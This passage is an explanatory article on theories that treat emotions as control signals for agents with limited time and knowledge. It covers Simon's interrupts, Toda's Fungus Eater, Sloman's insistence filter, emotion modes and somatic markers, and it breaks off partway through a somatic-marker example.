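# Emotions as control signals that any bounded agent might need

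## What it means to call an emotion a control signal

Emotions are short responses to events that matter to a person or an animal, such as fear of a dog, anger at an insult, or joy at good news. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, and a philosophical tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle treats emotions largely as a source of irrational behaviour. Many modern theorists start from what emotions do. On their account, emotions such as fear interrupt a task when something urgent happens, set priorities among goals, narrow a long list of options to a few, and adjust how an animal learns and explores. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), proposed an early version in 1967, describing emotion as an interrupt system for a mind with many goals and little time.

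Theories of this kind hold that agents need emotions because their knowledge and computing power are limited. Aapo Hyvärinen, a computer scientist, argues in *Emotions and desires as interrupts* that an agent with complete knowledge of the world and unlimited computing power would perhaps have no use for emotions, because its planning system would find the best course of action. Real agents, whether people crossing a road, robots, or programs that have to act before they have finished calculating, know only part of what is going on and can work through only some of their options. Some theorists therefore expect machines to need something like emotions too.

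### The vocabulary

Affect is the broadest term, covering emotions, moods, desires and preferences. An emotion is a fairly short affective state about something in particular, while a mood lasts longer and has no single object. Someone can be gloomy for a week without being gloomy about anything. Valence is how good or bad a state or thing seems. Hyvärinen treats it as a quick estimate of how well things will go from here, which is why the sight of chocolate can distract a shopper who came in for bread. Psychologists often place emotions on a map with valence on one axis and arousal, the level of activation, on the other. Fear has negative valence and high arousal. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, report the common complaint that such a map has trouble separating anger from disgust.

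Appraisal theorists handle that case better. An appraisal is an evaluation of a situation against the agent's concerns, the things it is disposed to protect or pursue. It covers whether the situation is new, whether it affects anything that matters to the agent, and whether the agent can do something about it. On this view, people get angry when they judge that an event harms their goals, that somebody is responsible, and that they have some power to respond. Moerland and colleagues add that appraisal theories describe the structure of emotions well but do much less to explain what emotions are for.

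These boundaries are partly a matter of convention. Psychologists usually don't count desire as an emotion, but Hyvärinen counts acute, burning desire as one because it seizes attention much as fear does. The psychologist Masanao Toda found the everyday word "emotion" so ambiguous that in *Computational aspects of the urge theory* (1994) he replaced it with his own terms "urge activity plan", "mood-state" and "emotional attitude".

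A bounded agent has limited time, knowledge, memory or computing power, so it cannot fully work out the best action. The idea comes from Simon's work on bounded rationality. *Emotions as a mechanism for boundedly rational agents*, by Muramatsu and Hanoch, starts from Simon's warning that an account of human rationality is inadequate unless it identifies what emotions contribute to choice.

A control signal is an internal state that exists to change how the rest of the system works, for example what it attends to or how fast it learns. Suppose a robot has a battery gauge, and a low reading makes its planner drop the current task and look for a charging point. The reading is a control signal because it is there to cause that change. Low voltage may also slow the robot's motors, but that is only a side effect, so the voltage itself is not a control signal.

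Fear shows the same contrast. Suppose someone is walking home and thinking about dinner when a car comes at them. Recognising the car gives them a fact that they could in principle use in planning like any other. Fear also stops the thoughts about dinner, suspends the walk home, and directs all available resources to deciding where to jump. Hyvärinen points out that people can detect a threat without this interruption if further evaluation finds it minor or far off. Habits differ from fear too. The sight of a familiar street may start someone humming, and the humming may be as rigid and automatic as flight, but it rarely makes them abandon what they were doing.

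### What an emotion does, how it feels and how it shows

Fear includes the conscious experience of being afraid, outward signs such as a scream or a facial expression, bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat, and the processing that redirects attention and prepares an escape. Hyvärinen counts all of these as parts of the emotion but concentrates on the processing. Other theorists think the felt experience is what makes a state an emotion, so they would not call an unfelt state fear even if it performed all of fear's functions.

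Much of the confusion over machine emotion comes from conflating these components. An engineer can build a robot whose eyes widen whenever somebody shouts but whose behavior doesn't otherwise change. That robot expresses fear without any of fear's function. A warehouse robot that abandons its load and backs away from a falling shelf has some of that function but doesn't express fear. We can't tell from either design whether the robot feels anything. Van Heijst and colleagues (2023), writing about human emotion, ask researchers to describe carefully which aspect of emotion they are studying, because otherwise evidence from different studies can't converge on an explanation.

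A functional emotion is an internal state that performs some of the functions of an emotion, whether or not anyone feels it. Theorists who call emotions control signals are referring to these functions.

### Reward, value and prediction error

Much of the work on machine emotion uses quantities from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent learns from trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. Value is the total future reward that the agent expects from a state or an action. Later rewards usually count for less, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much less. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size and a reward two steps away for 81%.

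Suppose a mining robot scores one point for each lump of ore and estimates the value of turning into the northern valley at 4. It turns in, finds one lump, and reaches a spot where its best next action has an estimated value of 5. This suggests that the turn was worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 1.5 more than the robot's original estimate. That difference is the reward prediction error. In the simplest case, where nothing follows the reward, the error is the reward obtained minus the reward expected.

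The agent then multiplies the error by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to its estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the northern valley rises from 4 to 4.15. If the robot had found nothing and reached a spot worth only 3, the error would have been 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3, and the estimate would have dropped to 3.87. This is the update in Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms that Moerland and colleagues describe. It needs no map of the planet or theory of where ore comes from, so even a very limited agent can run it.

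Besides extrinsic rewards, which depend on things in the world such as food or ore, an agent can have intrinsic rewards, which depend on its own history and its model of the world. The usual example is curiosity, which can make a place rewarding because it is unfamiliar, whatever it contains.

### Toda's Fungus Eater

Toda (1924–2006), who trained as a theoretical physicist, invented the robot that has become the field's stock example. The *Hokkaido Report of Psychology* issued his first account, *The Design of a Fungus-Eater*, in August 1961, and the published version followed in 1962. The robot mines uranium ore alone on an undiscovered planet called Taros. It gets the energy to move by eating wild fungi that grow at random across the ground, and it stops permanently if it runs out of fungus.

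Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier retell Toda's story in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of their textbook on intelligence, and caution that Toda might not accept their interpretation. In their version, every activity uses energy, including thinking. The robot is too far away for remote control, nobody is there to repair it, and its only information comes from its own sensors. According to Pfeifer and Scheier, Toda wanted an alternative to laboratory studies of memory, perception or emotion in isolation. A complete creature, even a very simple one, has to combine these abilities and decide what to do next.

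Toda and his collaborators turned the story into a series of games they could solve mathematically. In the simple versions, the robot moves along a chain of junctions and picks one of two paths at each. A path holds one lump of ore, one fungus or nothing. The robot can see only as far as the next junction, and each step burns one unit of fuel. The choice is hard only when one path has ore and the other has fungus.

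Toda and Miyamae (1967), in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, begin with a robot that never dies of old age, in a world where ore and fungus always appear together. Let *p* be the chance that the pair appears on a given step, and *a* the number of steps that one fungus fuels. The robot should always take the ore if *p* × *a* is less than one, and always take the fungus if it is more. By eating, the robot gives up one lump of ore now for *a* more steps, each with a chance *p* of offering ore, so it gains *p* × *a* lumps on average. If *p* is 0.25 and *a* is 3, it gives up one lump to gain 0.75 of a lump, so it should mine until it starves. If *p* is 0.5, it gains 1.5 lumps, so it should eat. It should then keep eating forever and never mine anything, a result that Toda and Miyamae call a mathematical fiction.

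The rule becomes more realistic when the robot has a fixed lifespan and ore and fungus appear independently of each other. Nakahara and Toda (1964) found in *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4* that the best choice then depends on how much fuel is left. For example, a robot might need exactly one more fungus to last until its final day, on ground where each step offers fungus with probability 0.2 and ore with probability 0.5, and where one fungus fuels three steps.

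- With fuel for four steps and seven steps of life left, eating secures the remaining six steps, which yield 3 lumps on average. Taking the ore gives one lump at once and leaves fuel for three steps. The chance of meeting no fungus in those three steps is 51%, and the robot then collects 1.5 more lumps on average before it starves. Otherwise it collects 2.5 more. The total comes to 2.99, so the robot should eat.
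- With fuel for five steps and eight steps of life left, eating yields 3.5 lumps and mining yields 3.59, so the robot should mine.

The two paths look the same in both cases, and only the robot's internal state differs. A one-unit drop in its fuel store reverses its choice, and to an observer the robot has become hungry.

Toda and Miyamae point out that their robot has no feelings and that survival is not part of its goal. It looks greedy for fungus and seems to want to live only because staying alive is usually a good way to get more ore. They therefore distinguish ore, which has end value, from fungus, which has value only as a means. The robot is also hardly a bounded agent, since it knows the exact odds of finding ore and fungus, and its designers have already computed the best rule, which they could find only by numerical methods for this version of the game.

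People did worse. Most of the students who played followed a clear rule about when to switch to fungus, but the rule was nearly always a straight line that ignored changes in how common fungus and ore were. Toda and Miyamae put little trust in the result, partly because their large display of coloured lamps distracted the players and sometimes malfunctioned. Still, a crude rule that is easy to apply is roughly what one would expect from a player who cannot do the sums.

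In his later work, Toda argued that such a robot would need emotions, in the functional sense, so that it could act quickly. He proposed this urge theory in the early 1980s. *Reconstructing Masanao Toda's theory of civilization* (Miyata, 2021) locates it in his 1982 book *Man, Robot, and Society*. According to *From Toda's urge theory to the commitment theory of emotions* (Aubé, 2001), Toda saw emotions as rational survival programs, shaped by evolution, that let an organism deal with critical situations in reasonable time. He now imagined a whole community of Fungus Eaters and gave them "urges", built-in routines that make a decision and carry out the plan. Fear, for instance, would switch a creature in the wild from exploring to looking for an escape.

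Two features of the urge theory limit what it shows about a solitary robot. First, Toda held that most human emotions are social and exist to make cooperation in groups possible, so a lone miner on Taros would have little use for them. Second, the list of urges includes hunger and startle, which Aubé (1998) argues in *Designing Adaptive Cooperating Animats Will Require Designing Emotions* are probably not emotions. In the vocabulary above, the fuel threshold in the mining game is affect because it works like a desire, and it is a control signal if the robot has a state that tracks it, but it is not yet an emotion.

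### The convergence argument

Convergence occurs when systems independently arrive at the same solution because they face the same problem. For example, octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved similar camera-like eyes because there are only so many good ways to form an image. The same argument can be applied to emotion.

1. Bounded agents that act in a changing world share certain problems. They have several concerns at once, events surprise them, and they must often act before they have finished working out what to do.
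2. Good solutions to these problems share a mechanism: a fast and cheap appraisal of events against the agent's concerns, which sets off internal states that redirect attention, reorder priorities or change how the agent learns.
3. In humans, emotion is what does this.
4. So artificial agents that face the same problems and solve them well would have something like emotions.

The Fungus Eater mainly supports the claim about shared problems, because its difficulties come from its situation and not from having a human brain. Whether good solutions share a mechanism is a question for mathematics and engineering, while the claim about humans is a question for psychology and neuroscience. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that some process such as evolution, training or deliberate design gives agents a good solution, since one can exist without any agent having it.

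Whether any bounded agent might need something like emotions depends a good deal on what "something like" covers. If it includes any mechanism that lets one task interrupt another, an ordinary computer operating system qualifies and the claim is nearly trivial. If it requires a pounding heart and a frightened face, hardly any machine could qualify. The version worth arguing about is between these, and it requires states that respond to appraisals and change several parts of the system together.

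Even with that settled, people who accept the argument may draw conclusions of different strength. Some conclude that functional emotions are possible in artificial agents. One working example is enough to establish this, whether or not an engineer designed it. Moerland and colleagues review 52 papers in which researchers give learning agents emotion-like quantities, sometimes to improve learning and sometimes to make a robot easier for people to understand.

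Others mean that most capable agents under these limits would end up with such states, including agents whose makers never thought about emotion. Hand-built examples cannot establish this. We would need evidence of how many agents solve the problem some other way when they are free to do so.

The strongest claim is that no bounded agent could cope well without functional emotions. *Analysis of a model of emotions* attributes a similar view to many theorists, who hold that a machine with needs, constant difficulties, and limited power and knowledge would have to be emotional to survive. A single bounded agent that copes well without functional emotions would refute the claim.

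## How emotions interrupt a task and set priorities

An agent that can attend to only a few things at once needs a way to move from one to the next and a way to drop its current task when something more urgent comes up. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, proposed that emotion interrupts the current task in such cases. He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that computer programs lacked three features of human thought: it develops over a lifetime, begins in close association with emotions, and nearly always serves several motives at once. Simon left development to another paper and tried to show that an ordinary information-processing system could have the other two features.

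### A processor that does one thing at a time

Simon assumes that the human nervous system is basically a serial processor, doing only a few things at a time. To make this precise, he measures time in units of about a tenth of a second, roughly what the simplest reflex takes, and content in "chunks", which are single familiar items such as a digit or a short word. The processes that run during a tenth of a second affect only about seven of the chunks in a person's memory, and larger pieces of thinking are long sequences of these small steps. Memorising one pair of nonsense syllables can take 30 seconds, and not much else happens meanwhile.

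Part of his evidence is that people can attend to only a few things at once. He also argues that a highly parallel system would have trouble behaving coherently. If two components run at the same time and use each other's results, each must track how recent those results are, and the more often they interact, the tighter the timing has to be. A serial process has to coordinate this timing. People can pat their heads while rubbing their stomachs only by running one program that supervises both hands.

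The argument about timing doesn't depend on neurons, so it applies to machines as well. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, distinguish limits inside an agent, such as how many goals it can plan for at once, from limits outside it. Adding processors can ease the internal limits, but a robot still can't be in two places at once.

The obvious way to run a serial processor is with a hierarchy of goals. In Simon's example, a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street calls a smaller program for walking one block and another for crossing an intersection, and repeats them until it arrives. Every step serves the top goal. People, by contrast, interrupt what they are doing when they feel hungry or afraid or notice a sudden movement, even if it has nothing to do with their current goal.

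### Four ways to stop, and a queue

For several goals to take turns, work on each one must be able to stop, and Simon lists four ways this can happen. A chess program may stop searching because it has found checkmate (aspiration achievement) or a move that is good enough, such as one that wins at least a pawn (satisficing). It may also run out of time and take the best move so far (impatience), or try a fixed set of methods and find that they all fail (discouragement). Impatience and discouragement are also names of feelings, but here they name only stopping rules, and chess programs of the 1960s already had rules of this kind.

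Once goals can end, the simplest way to serve several needs is to queue them. If an animal gets thirsty while building a nest, it drinks when the nest is done. A need that recurs on a regular schedule, such as sleep, can have a fixed slot in the day. According to Simon, this works only if the needs together take up a small fraction of the agent's time on average, and each need arises well before it becomes critical. Hunger must begin early enough to allow for the expected search for food, so when it should begin depends on how much food the animal can store.

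A single goal can also combine several requirements. Simon describes a gentleman who satisfies his hunger by eating legally obtained, cooked roast beef with a knife and fork while dressed for dinner. Simon says that, for deciding when to stop, the dinner jacket could be called the goal just as well as the food. A serial agent can therefore serve many motives, in turn or together, and Simon says explicitly that it needs no special mechanism for emotion to do this.

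### Deadlines and the interrupt

The queue fails when a need has a deadline. Suppose Toda's Fungus Eater runs on a battery and recharges at a charging point instead of eating wild fungus. It has just begun a 60-minute mining job, and the charger is 15 minutes away. Its battery is at 50% and loses one percentage point a minute. With a queue, the robot won't recharge until the job is over, so its battery runs out at minute 50, with ten minutes of mining left and nobody to rescue it.

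If the robot also has a rule that suspends whatever it is doing when its charge falls to 20%, it leaves the seam at minute 30, travels for 15 minutes, and reaches the charger at minute 45 with 5% left. After recharging, it can go back and do the remaining 30 minutes of work.

The threshold has to suit the situation. At 10%, the robot would leave at minute 40 and run out of power five minutes short of the charger. At 40%, it would leave after only ten minutes of mining and arrive with 25% of its battery left. The 20% rule would fail if the robot were working 25 minutes away from the charger.

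An interrupt is useful even to a robot that can calculate at the start that it should leave at minute 30, because the interrupt depends on the battery's actual charge rather than a forecast. Suppose that after ten minutes the ore turns out to be harder than expected, and mining now uses two points of charge a minute. The charge falls from 40% to 20% by minute 20, which triggers the interrupt, and the robot leaves then and still arrives with 5%. If it kept to its schedule, it would run out of charge at minute 30, just as it was due to leave.

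Simon sets two requirements for an interrupt system. Some processing must go on all the time, or nearly all the time, to notice conditions that call for an interruption. The noticing process must also be able to set the current program aside, whether the agent later resumes or abandons it. A serial system can meet these requirements by switching very quickly between noticing and the main task. For bodily needs, Simon suggests a drive that rises with the hours of deprivation and becomes urgent when it crosses a threshold. The drive generally rises faster when the body has a smaller store of what it needs.

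He distinguishes three classes of urgent need:

- Uncertain events in the environment, such as a loud noise that warns of danger. People are more likely to notice these stimuli when they are both intense and unexpected.
- Physiological needs, in which an internal stimulus warns that some store is running out. The robot's battery belongs here.
- Associations in memory. Someone sitting in a quiet room may remember tomorrow's exam and become anxious, although nothing in the room has changed.

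A sudden, intense stimulus replaces the agent's current goals with new ones. It also arouses the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heartbeat and other automatic functions, and it produces feelings. Simon thinks that the change in the brain comes first and causes the arousal, which probably causes the feelings. His evidence is that animals still display normal emotional behaviour after extensive damage to the connections between the brain and the autonomic system. He concedes that his theory probably doesn't cover the intense emotion some people feel when they listen to music, because that arousal doesn't come from an interruption.

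An interrupt frees the agent to deal with an emergency, but the agent still needs to know what to do. Hyvärinen argues in *Emotions and desires as interrupts* that ready-made actions such as fleeing are useful here. Planning may take too long, and trial and error is a poor way to learn self-preservation because an agent can't learn from a mistake that kills it.

### When interruption does harm, and what practice changes

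Following the psychologist Donald Hebb, Simon holds that emotional stimuli interrupt behaviour more often than they disrupt it. The response is usually useful and can be elaborate, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft and carries out a series of purposeful actions.

A stimulus that is persistent as well as intense causes trouble because it keeps interrupting the response to it. If the Fungus Eater's alarm goes off every minute while its charge is below 20%, and each alarm makes the robot restart a two-minute calculation of the route to the charger, the robot never leaves. A sensible designer would silence the alarm once the response was under way, or at least stop it from restarting the calculation. People have less control over their alarms, and someone too frightened to finish thinking about where the exit is has the same problem as the robot.

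Simon gives two reasons why practice usually makes a situation less emotional. The first is that skill reduces the need for interruption. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road, but a skilled cyclist has a single program for talking while keeping balance. The second is that responses to interruptions improve. Beginners tend to overcorrect, which causes the next interruption, while experienced riders make small adjustments that don't. But an agent that fails to meet an urgent need may learn from the painful result to respond more hastily and less suitably the next time.

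Simon uses the same reasoning to explain why dealing with other people is so emotional. Other people are the most active and unpredictable part of a person's surroundings, and much depends on them. As people grow up, they learn more social cues that can interrupt them, but they also learn to anticipate what others will do, as an experienced salesman does with customers. Simon admits that because these two kinds of learning have opposite effects, the theory doesn't predict whether people become more or less emotional with age. He relies on common observation to say that emotionality usually grows through adolescence and then slowly declines.

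This implies that an artificial agent's need for interrupts depends on its surroundings as well as its limits. A factory robot with very little computing power may hardly need them if its engineers have foreseen every event on the line, while a far more capable robot may need them often on a crowded street.

### Motives that disturb other motives

Unlike the Fungus Eater, which has one job and one competing need, people have many concerns, few of which can be read from a gauge, and a new concern can arise while they are still dealing with an old one. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, look for the origin of emotion in how such concerns interact. In their account, an event fulfils or violates a motive, in reality or only in imagination, or sets off a "motive-generator", and the effects can disturb processes that other motives have started. For example, a woman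 who is writing a report hears that her brother has been in an accident. The news violates one of her strongest motives and creates several new ones, such as phoning the hospital and finding a train, and she can't keep her mind on the report. Sloman and Croucher conclude that to understand emotions we have to understand motives and the overall architecture of a mind.

Sloman and Croucher predict in their title that robots will have emotions, even if no engineer builds an emotion module. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) explains the reasoning with Sloman and Croucher's analogy to thrashing in computers. An operating system thrashes when it has too many tasks for its resources and spends its effort on managing them instead of completing them. This happens without anyone designing it, because the computer has to share limited resources among many tasks and the mechanisms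 for sharing them can become overloaded.

In *Emotions*, a message to an online AI discussion group, Sloman (1990) restated the argument that intelligent agents with limited resources and many changing motives, in a complex and largely unpredictable world, need mechanisms that can "incidentally" generate emotional states. He added that *feeling* emotions also requires self-monitoring mechanisms, and that the full human range, including nausea and being startled, would require a human-like physiology or a simulation of one. But he thought a more or less disembodied intelligence with the right architecture could be excited about an expected mathematical discovery and sorrowful when it came to nothing.

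Sloman's claim differs from Simon's, although he credits Simon with the key idea. Simon treats emotion as the interrupt mechanism itself, so a designer who wants the robot to survive has to include it. Sloman treats emotions as side effects of other mechanisms that the robot needs, and an engineer might have reason to reduce them, as computer engineers try to reduce thrashing. One can accept Sloman's prediction and still deny that emotions are useful, and by 2004 he was denying that intelligence requires them.

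### Insistence and the filter

An agent with many motives has to decide which of them deserve its attention. Examining each new motive carefully would use up the attention the agent is trying to protect. If the planner has to work out whether a noise matters, for example, the noise has already taken some of that attention. A process that uses less attention than the planner therefore has to make the first decision.

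A full assessment of a goal, as Beaudoin and Sloman describe it, would cover its importance, its urgency, the effort and resources it requires, and the opportunities to achieve it. A goal may matter for its own sake or only as a means to something else. Some goals have a deadline, such as catching the five o'clock train. With others, the outcome gets steadily worse with delay, as when an essay loses five marks for each day it is late. Urgency doesn't always rise with time, since the right moment for planting seeds comes round every year. Some goals become easy to achieve when the agent happens to be in the right place. The agent may not be able to rank goals that serve concerns with no common scale, such as keeping healthy and keeping friends.

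Sloman's shortcut is insistence, a quick and rough measure of a motive's importance and urgency. A filter lets a motive reach the planner only if its insistence exceeds a threshold, which is higher when the agent is busy with something important and urgent. Beaudoin and colleagues give the example of a hungry agent that spots a rare source of energy while it is under attack. The sight produces a motive to approach the food. This motive would reach the planner in calmer conditions, but the attack raises the threshold so much that the filter may block it.

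Simon similarly suggested that a stronger drive should make an animal less sensitive to interruption, but he had no separate measure of how strongly a motive tends to draw attention. Beaudoin and colleagues call this measure insistence and count it as one of the main advances over his theory.

Beaudoin and Sloman designed a simulated nursery as a test case for the filter. An immobile robot "nursemaid" looks after robot babies by sending instructions to simple robot "nannies", which report problems to it. Babies can fall into ditches, fall ill, or run out of battery. Overcrowding makes some babies hit others, and the hitters have to be kept apart until the tendency wears off. The nannies' batteries run down too, and it takes two ordinary nannies to carry a third to the charging point. The nursemaid gets more reports than it can deal with, and each could be a reason to drop its current plan.

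Suppose the nursemaid needs two minutes to consider a report and find its place in the plan again. If one report gets through the filter every ten minutes, the nursemaid loses a fifth of its time. If one gets through every two minutes, it has no time to plan, and the babies are worse off than if it had ignored most of the reports. This is called thrashing, and it happens when the filter is too low, as in a nervous person. When the filter is too high, as in an oblivious person, the nursemaid finishes its timetable for the charging point while a baby rolls into a ditch.

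No fixed threshold can block every trivial motive and let every vital one through, because insistence is only a guess at how much a motive matters. Some trivial motives will score high and some vital ones low, so raising the threshold blocks more of both. The threshold can still change with the situation, and the scoring can improve with experience. Beaudoin and colleagues also allow for filters that use rules for particular things, so that a parent may come to notice any threat to their child, whatever else is going on.

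The filter's mistakes can also persist. Careful thought may fail to lower a motive's insistence, because insistence doesn't depend on careful thought. An agent can reject a motive for good reasons and find it back in its attention a minute later. Beaudoin and colleagues call this state *perturbance*, and their examples are grief, in which memories of the dead person keep returning, and the early stage of romantic love. A tune that sticks in someone's head is an extreme case, since it is insistent but neither important nor urgent. Unlike Simon, Beaudoin and colleagues also hold that a motive can influence thinking without interrupting it. It may use up part of the agent's capacity, or make its reasoning slower and more careful.

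Insistence explains why people can't just decide to stop being upset, which a simple alarm doesn't explain. It has less support as an account of the human brain, because the nursery paper proposes a program that Beaudoin was still writing, and the application to grief rests on a reinterpretation of one case. The theory does suggest what to look for in an artificial agent. According to *Analysis of a model of emotions*, a system that is busy with a minor task should turn its attention to a high-priority concern when an event touches on it. If the task and the concern have equal priority, the system should at least show signs of distraction. The psychologist Nico Frijda calls this "control precedence".

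### A mode for the whole system

Interrupts and filters determine when an agent switches tasks, but not what state it should be in afterward. Fear, for example, lasts beyond the moment it begins. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, built on Simon's theory to address this. They describe the mind as a collection of largely independent modules, each with its own goal, managed by something like a computer's operating system. In their account, emotions arise at "junctures" in plans, where the agent's conscious or unconscious evaluation of a plan's chance of success changes.

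They identify five basic emotions, largely because people in different cultures recognise the same facial expressions for them, and they say that further evidence may change the number. Each one goes with a type of juncture and a change in what the agent does:

| Emotion | What happens to the plan | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | It is achieving its subgoals | Continues, with changes where needed |
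| Sadness | A major plan fails, or the agent loses an active goal | Does nothing, or looks for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens the agent's survival | Stops, watches its surroundings, or escapes |
| Anger | Something frustrates the plan | Tries harder, or attacks |
| Disgust | Something offends the sense of taste | Rejects the substance, or withdraws |

In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's example of anxiety, someone watching television alone in the house hears a door open. The fright interrupts the viewing, prepares the person to escape or respond, and then keeps them watchful for a while. Oatley and Johnson-Laird call this lasting state an "emotion mode". It keeps one concern as the priority until the agent has dealt with it or given it up. Happiness fits this scheme better than it fits Simon's, since a plan that is going well doesn't need to be interrupted.

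An emotion signal starts a mode by spreading through the whole system and switching some modules on and others off. It acts by simple causation, like a hormone. Most messages between modules have content that the receiving module has to decode, such as a description of the world or the result of a calculation, but an emotion signal has no internal structure and represents nothing.

A fire bell works in much the same way. It makes the same noise whatever is burning, and everyone responds without discussing it. The cook turns off the gas, and the teacher lines up the class. A phone call could give the fire's location, but somebody would have to answer it, understand the message and work out what each person should do. The bell is faster and requires less intelligence from the people responding, but it doesn't identify the cause. For adult humans, Oatley and Johnson-Laird therefore add a conscious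 evaluation that gives the mode a meaning. Sometimes the evaluation comes late, as when a man talks loudly and leans forward but feels angry only after someone asks him why he is angry.

A mode is also more flexible than a reflex. In many insects, a particular cue triggers a particular action, which fails badly when the surroundings change. An emotion mode brings up a small set of goals and possible actions, and the agent chooses among them. Oatley and Johnson-Laird speculate that fear evolved in animals that had several means of escape and had to choose between, say, freezing and running. Such a mode suits a bounded agent because it removes most of the options without fixing the response in advance.

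An agent can handle some setbacks without switching to a new mode. An experienced programmer who finds a mistake in a program can usually see how to fix it, and may even enjoy doing so. A novice with the same mistake may not know what input the computer needs, whether pressing a key will make things worse, or whether learning to program is worth the trouble. Oatley and Johnson-Laird say that a problem that is local for the expert has become global for the novice, who becomes anxious or angry.

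Beaudoin and Sloman object that this theory predicts far too many emotions. People revise their plans all day, and most of these revisions involve no emotion. Focusing on a few options isn't unique to emotion either. Oatley and Johnson-Laird could reply that a full emotion also needs bodily changes and a distinctive feeling, but then they would have to explain what causes those. The importance of the goal can't be the whole answer, because people sometimes rethink very important plans without emotion.

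The objection is serious for a theory of what people mean by "emotion". It does less damage to the claim that bounded agents benefit from whole-system modes, since a mode could be useful even if nobody would call it emotional. But it does show that a change in a plan's prospects is too weak a condition for triggering such a mode. An agent that went into emergency mode every time a bus was late would be no better off than the nursemaid with the low filter. Using insistence is one way to make the trigger more selective.

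### Superordinate programs

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby also describe emotions as states of the whole system, but they start from natural selection. In their view, the mind contains many specialised programs that can interfere with one another. A program that puts an animal to sleep is useful at night but disastrous when a predator is near. Escaping from a predator may also require several changes at once, such as a faster heartbeat and sharper hearing. Cosmides and Tooby propose that each emotion is a "superordinate program" that switches other programs on or off and adjusts them so that they work together. In *Human Emotions*, Al-Shawaf, Conroy-Beam and colleagues write that such a program might coordinate attention, perception, memory, categorisation, learning, energy use, physiology and behaviour.

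Oatley and Johnson-Laird propose a few general modes, which correspond to things that can happen to any plan. Cosmides and Tooby tie emotion programs to situations that recurred in our ancestors' lives, so there could be many programs, each with its own details. *Evolutionary explanations of emotions* similarly matches subtypes of fear to different kinds of threat. What people fear seems to fit this view. Hyvärinen points out in *Emotions and desires as interrupts* that people tend to fear snakes and spiders more than cars, although cars are much more dangerous, at least in modern cities.

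The two views imply different things for machines. The plans of any agent can succeed, fail, be blocked or be in danger, so Oatley and Johnson-Laird's modes could in principle suit a robot. A program shaped by ancestral predators would suit a robot only if the designers copied it or the robot's environment posed the same problems. The views are partly compatible, because the need for coordination may be general while the particular settings of human fear are a product of our history.

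### Does fear reorganise everything at once?

Both theories predict that fear changes attention, memory and action together, and that one central state is responsible. To support this, researchers have to show that a single internal state produces the whole pattern. It isn't enough to show that frightened people have racing hearts, narrow attention and a strong urge to run, because the systems behind these responses might each detect the threat and respond separately.

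Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce an emotional response when there is no threat to detect. Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences*, reports that stimulating particular sites readily elicits powerful, unlearned emotional responses. These sites are concentrated in old regions below the cortex, and the responses fall into seven types, including fear. This is good evidence that the brain has something like a switch for a whole pattern of response. It is weaker evidence about attention and memory, which an observer can't read directly from an animal's behaviour.

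Simon cited evidence that sudden, intense stimuli substantially disrupt the brain's normal pattern of electrical activity, which he interpreted as one set of goals replacing another. More recently, *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (Kauvar, Richman and colleagues, 2025) reports that emotional responses emerge across the brain in both humans and mice. Because mice share this pattern, it is unlikely to depend on human language or culture. But widespread activity could also come from many systems working separately, so its extent alone doesn't show that a single state controls the response.

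Witnesses to an armed robbery often remember the gun better than the face of the person holding it. Attention and memory evidently narrow together in these cases, but perhaps only because people remember what they look at. Fear may not be necessary, since an object that is merely out of place can have a similar effect. Al-Shawaf and colleagues describe the coordinating role of emotions as a hypothesis, and it is still a hypothesis for the full set of processes they list.

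## How somatic markers narrow a choice

An agent that has settled which concern comes first still has to choose what to do about it, often from more options than it can examine. In *The Somatic Marker Hypothesis and the Possible Functions of the Prefrontal Cortex* (1996), the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that emotion helps by marking options as good or bad before a person has reasoned about them. He called these marks somatic, from the Greek word for body, because he thought they were bodily responses or the brain's representation of such responses. The idea came from patients with brain damage who could still reason but made poor decisions.

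### Patients who reason well and choose badly

These patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region on the lower and inner surfaces of the front of the brain. Many had been intelligent, creative and successful. After the damage they had trouble planning both their workdays and the years ahead, and they picked unsuitable friends, partners and activities. They lost money, social standing and family ties as a result of these choices.

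The standard tests did not explain any of this. The patients had normal IQs, could learn new facts and skills, and did well on logic problems. Their language, attention and working memory were intact, and in the laboratory they could even draw on their social knowledge. Their difficulty was obvious to anyone who lived with them, but for years no test could detect it.

Damasio noticed that the patients also expressed and felt less emotion than their circumstances would normally produce. Since he could find no other impairment that explained their bad decisions, he concluded that the loss of emotion contributed to them. AI researchers have since cited these patients as a reason to give machines emotions, although Sloman objects that one injury can damage two abilities without either depending on the other.

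### The problem of too many options

According to Damasio, a person without markers has to compare every option by logic alone, working through each one's possible outcomes. With 12 options and five possible outcomes each, spending half a minute on each of the 60 outcomes would take half an hour. If each outcome leads to another choice of the same size, there are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations, which would take 30 hours.

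If a quick feeling of unease eliminates nine of the 12 options at each stage, the person has 15 pairs to consider at the first stage and 15 × 15 = 225 combinations over both, which takes a little under two hours. The time saved grows with each further stage, so pruning is most useful to an agent that has to plan ahead. However, an agent that prunes a good option never considers it.

Damasio thinks markers matter most when the future is very uncertain and past experience is relevant, as it usually is in personal and social decisions. Without them, he says, all the options look about equally good. The person then either deliberates slowly and makes mistakes, or chooses impulsively. Damasio reports both patterns in his patients.

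### From an outcome to a marker

The mechanism has several steps. Take a restaurant owner who once went into business with a charming stranger.

1. The stranger runs up debts in her name. When she finds out, her heart pounds and she feels sick.
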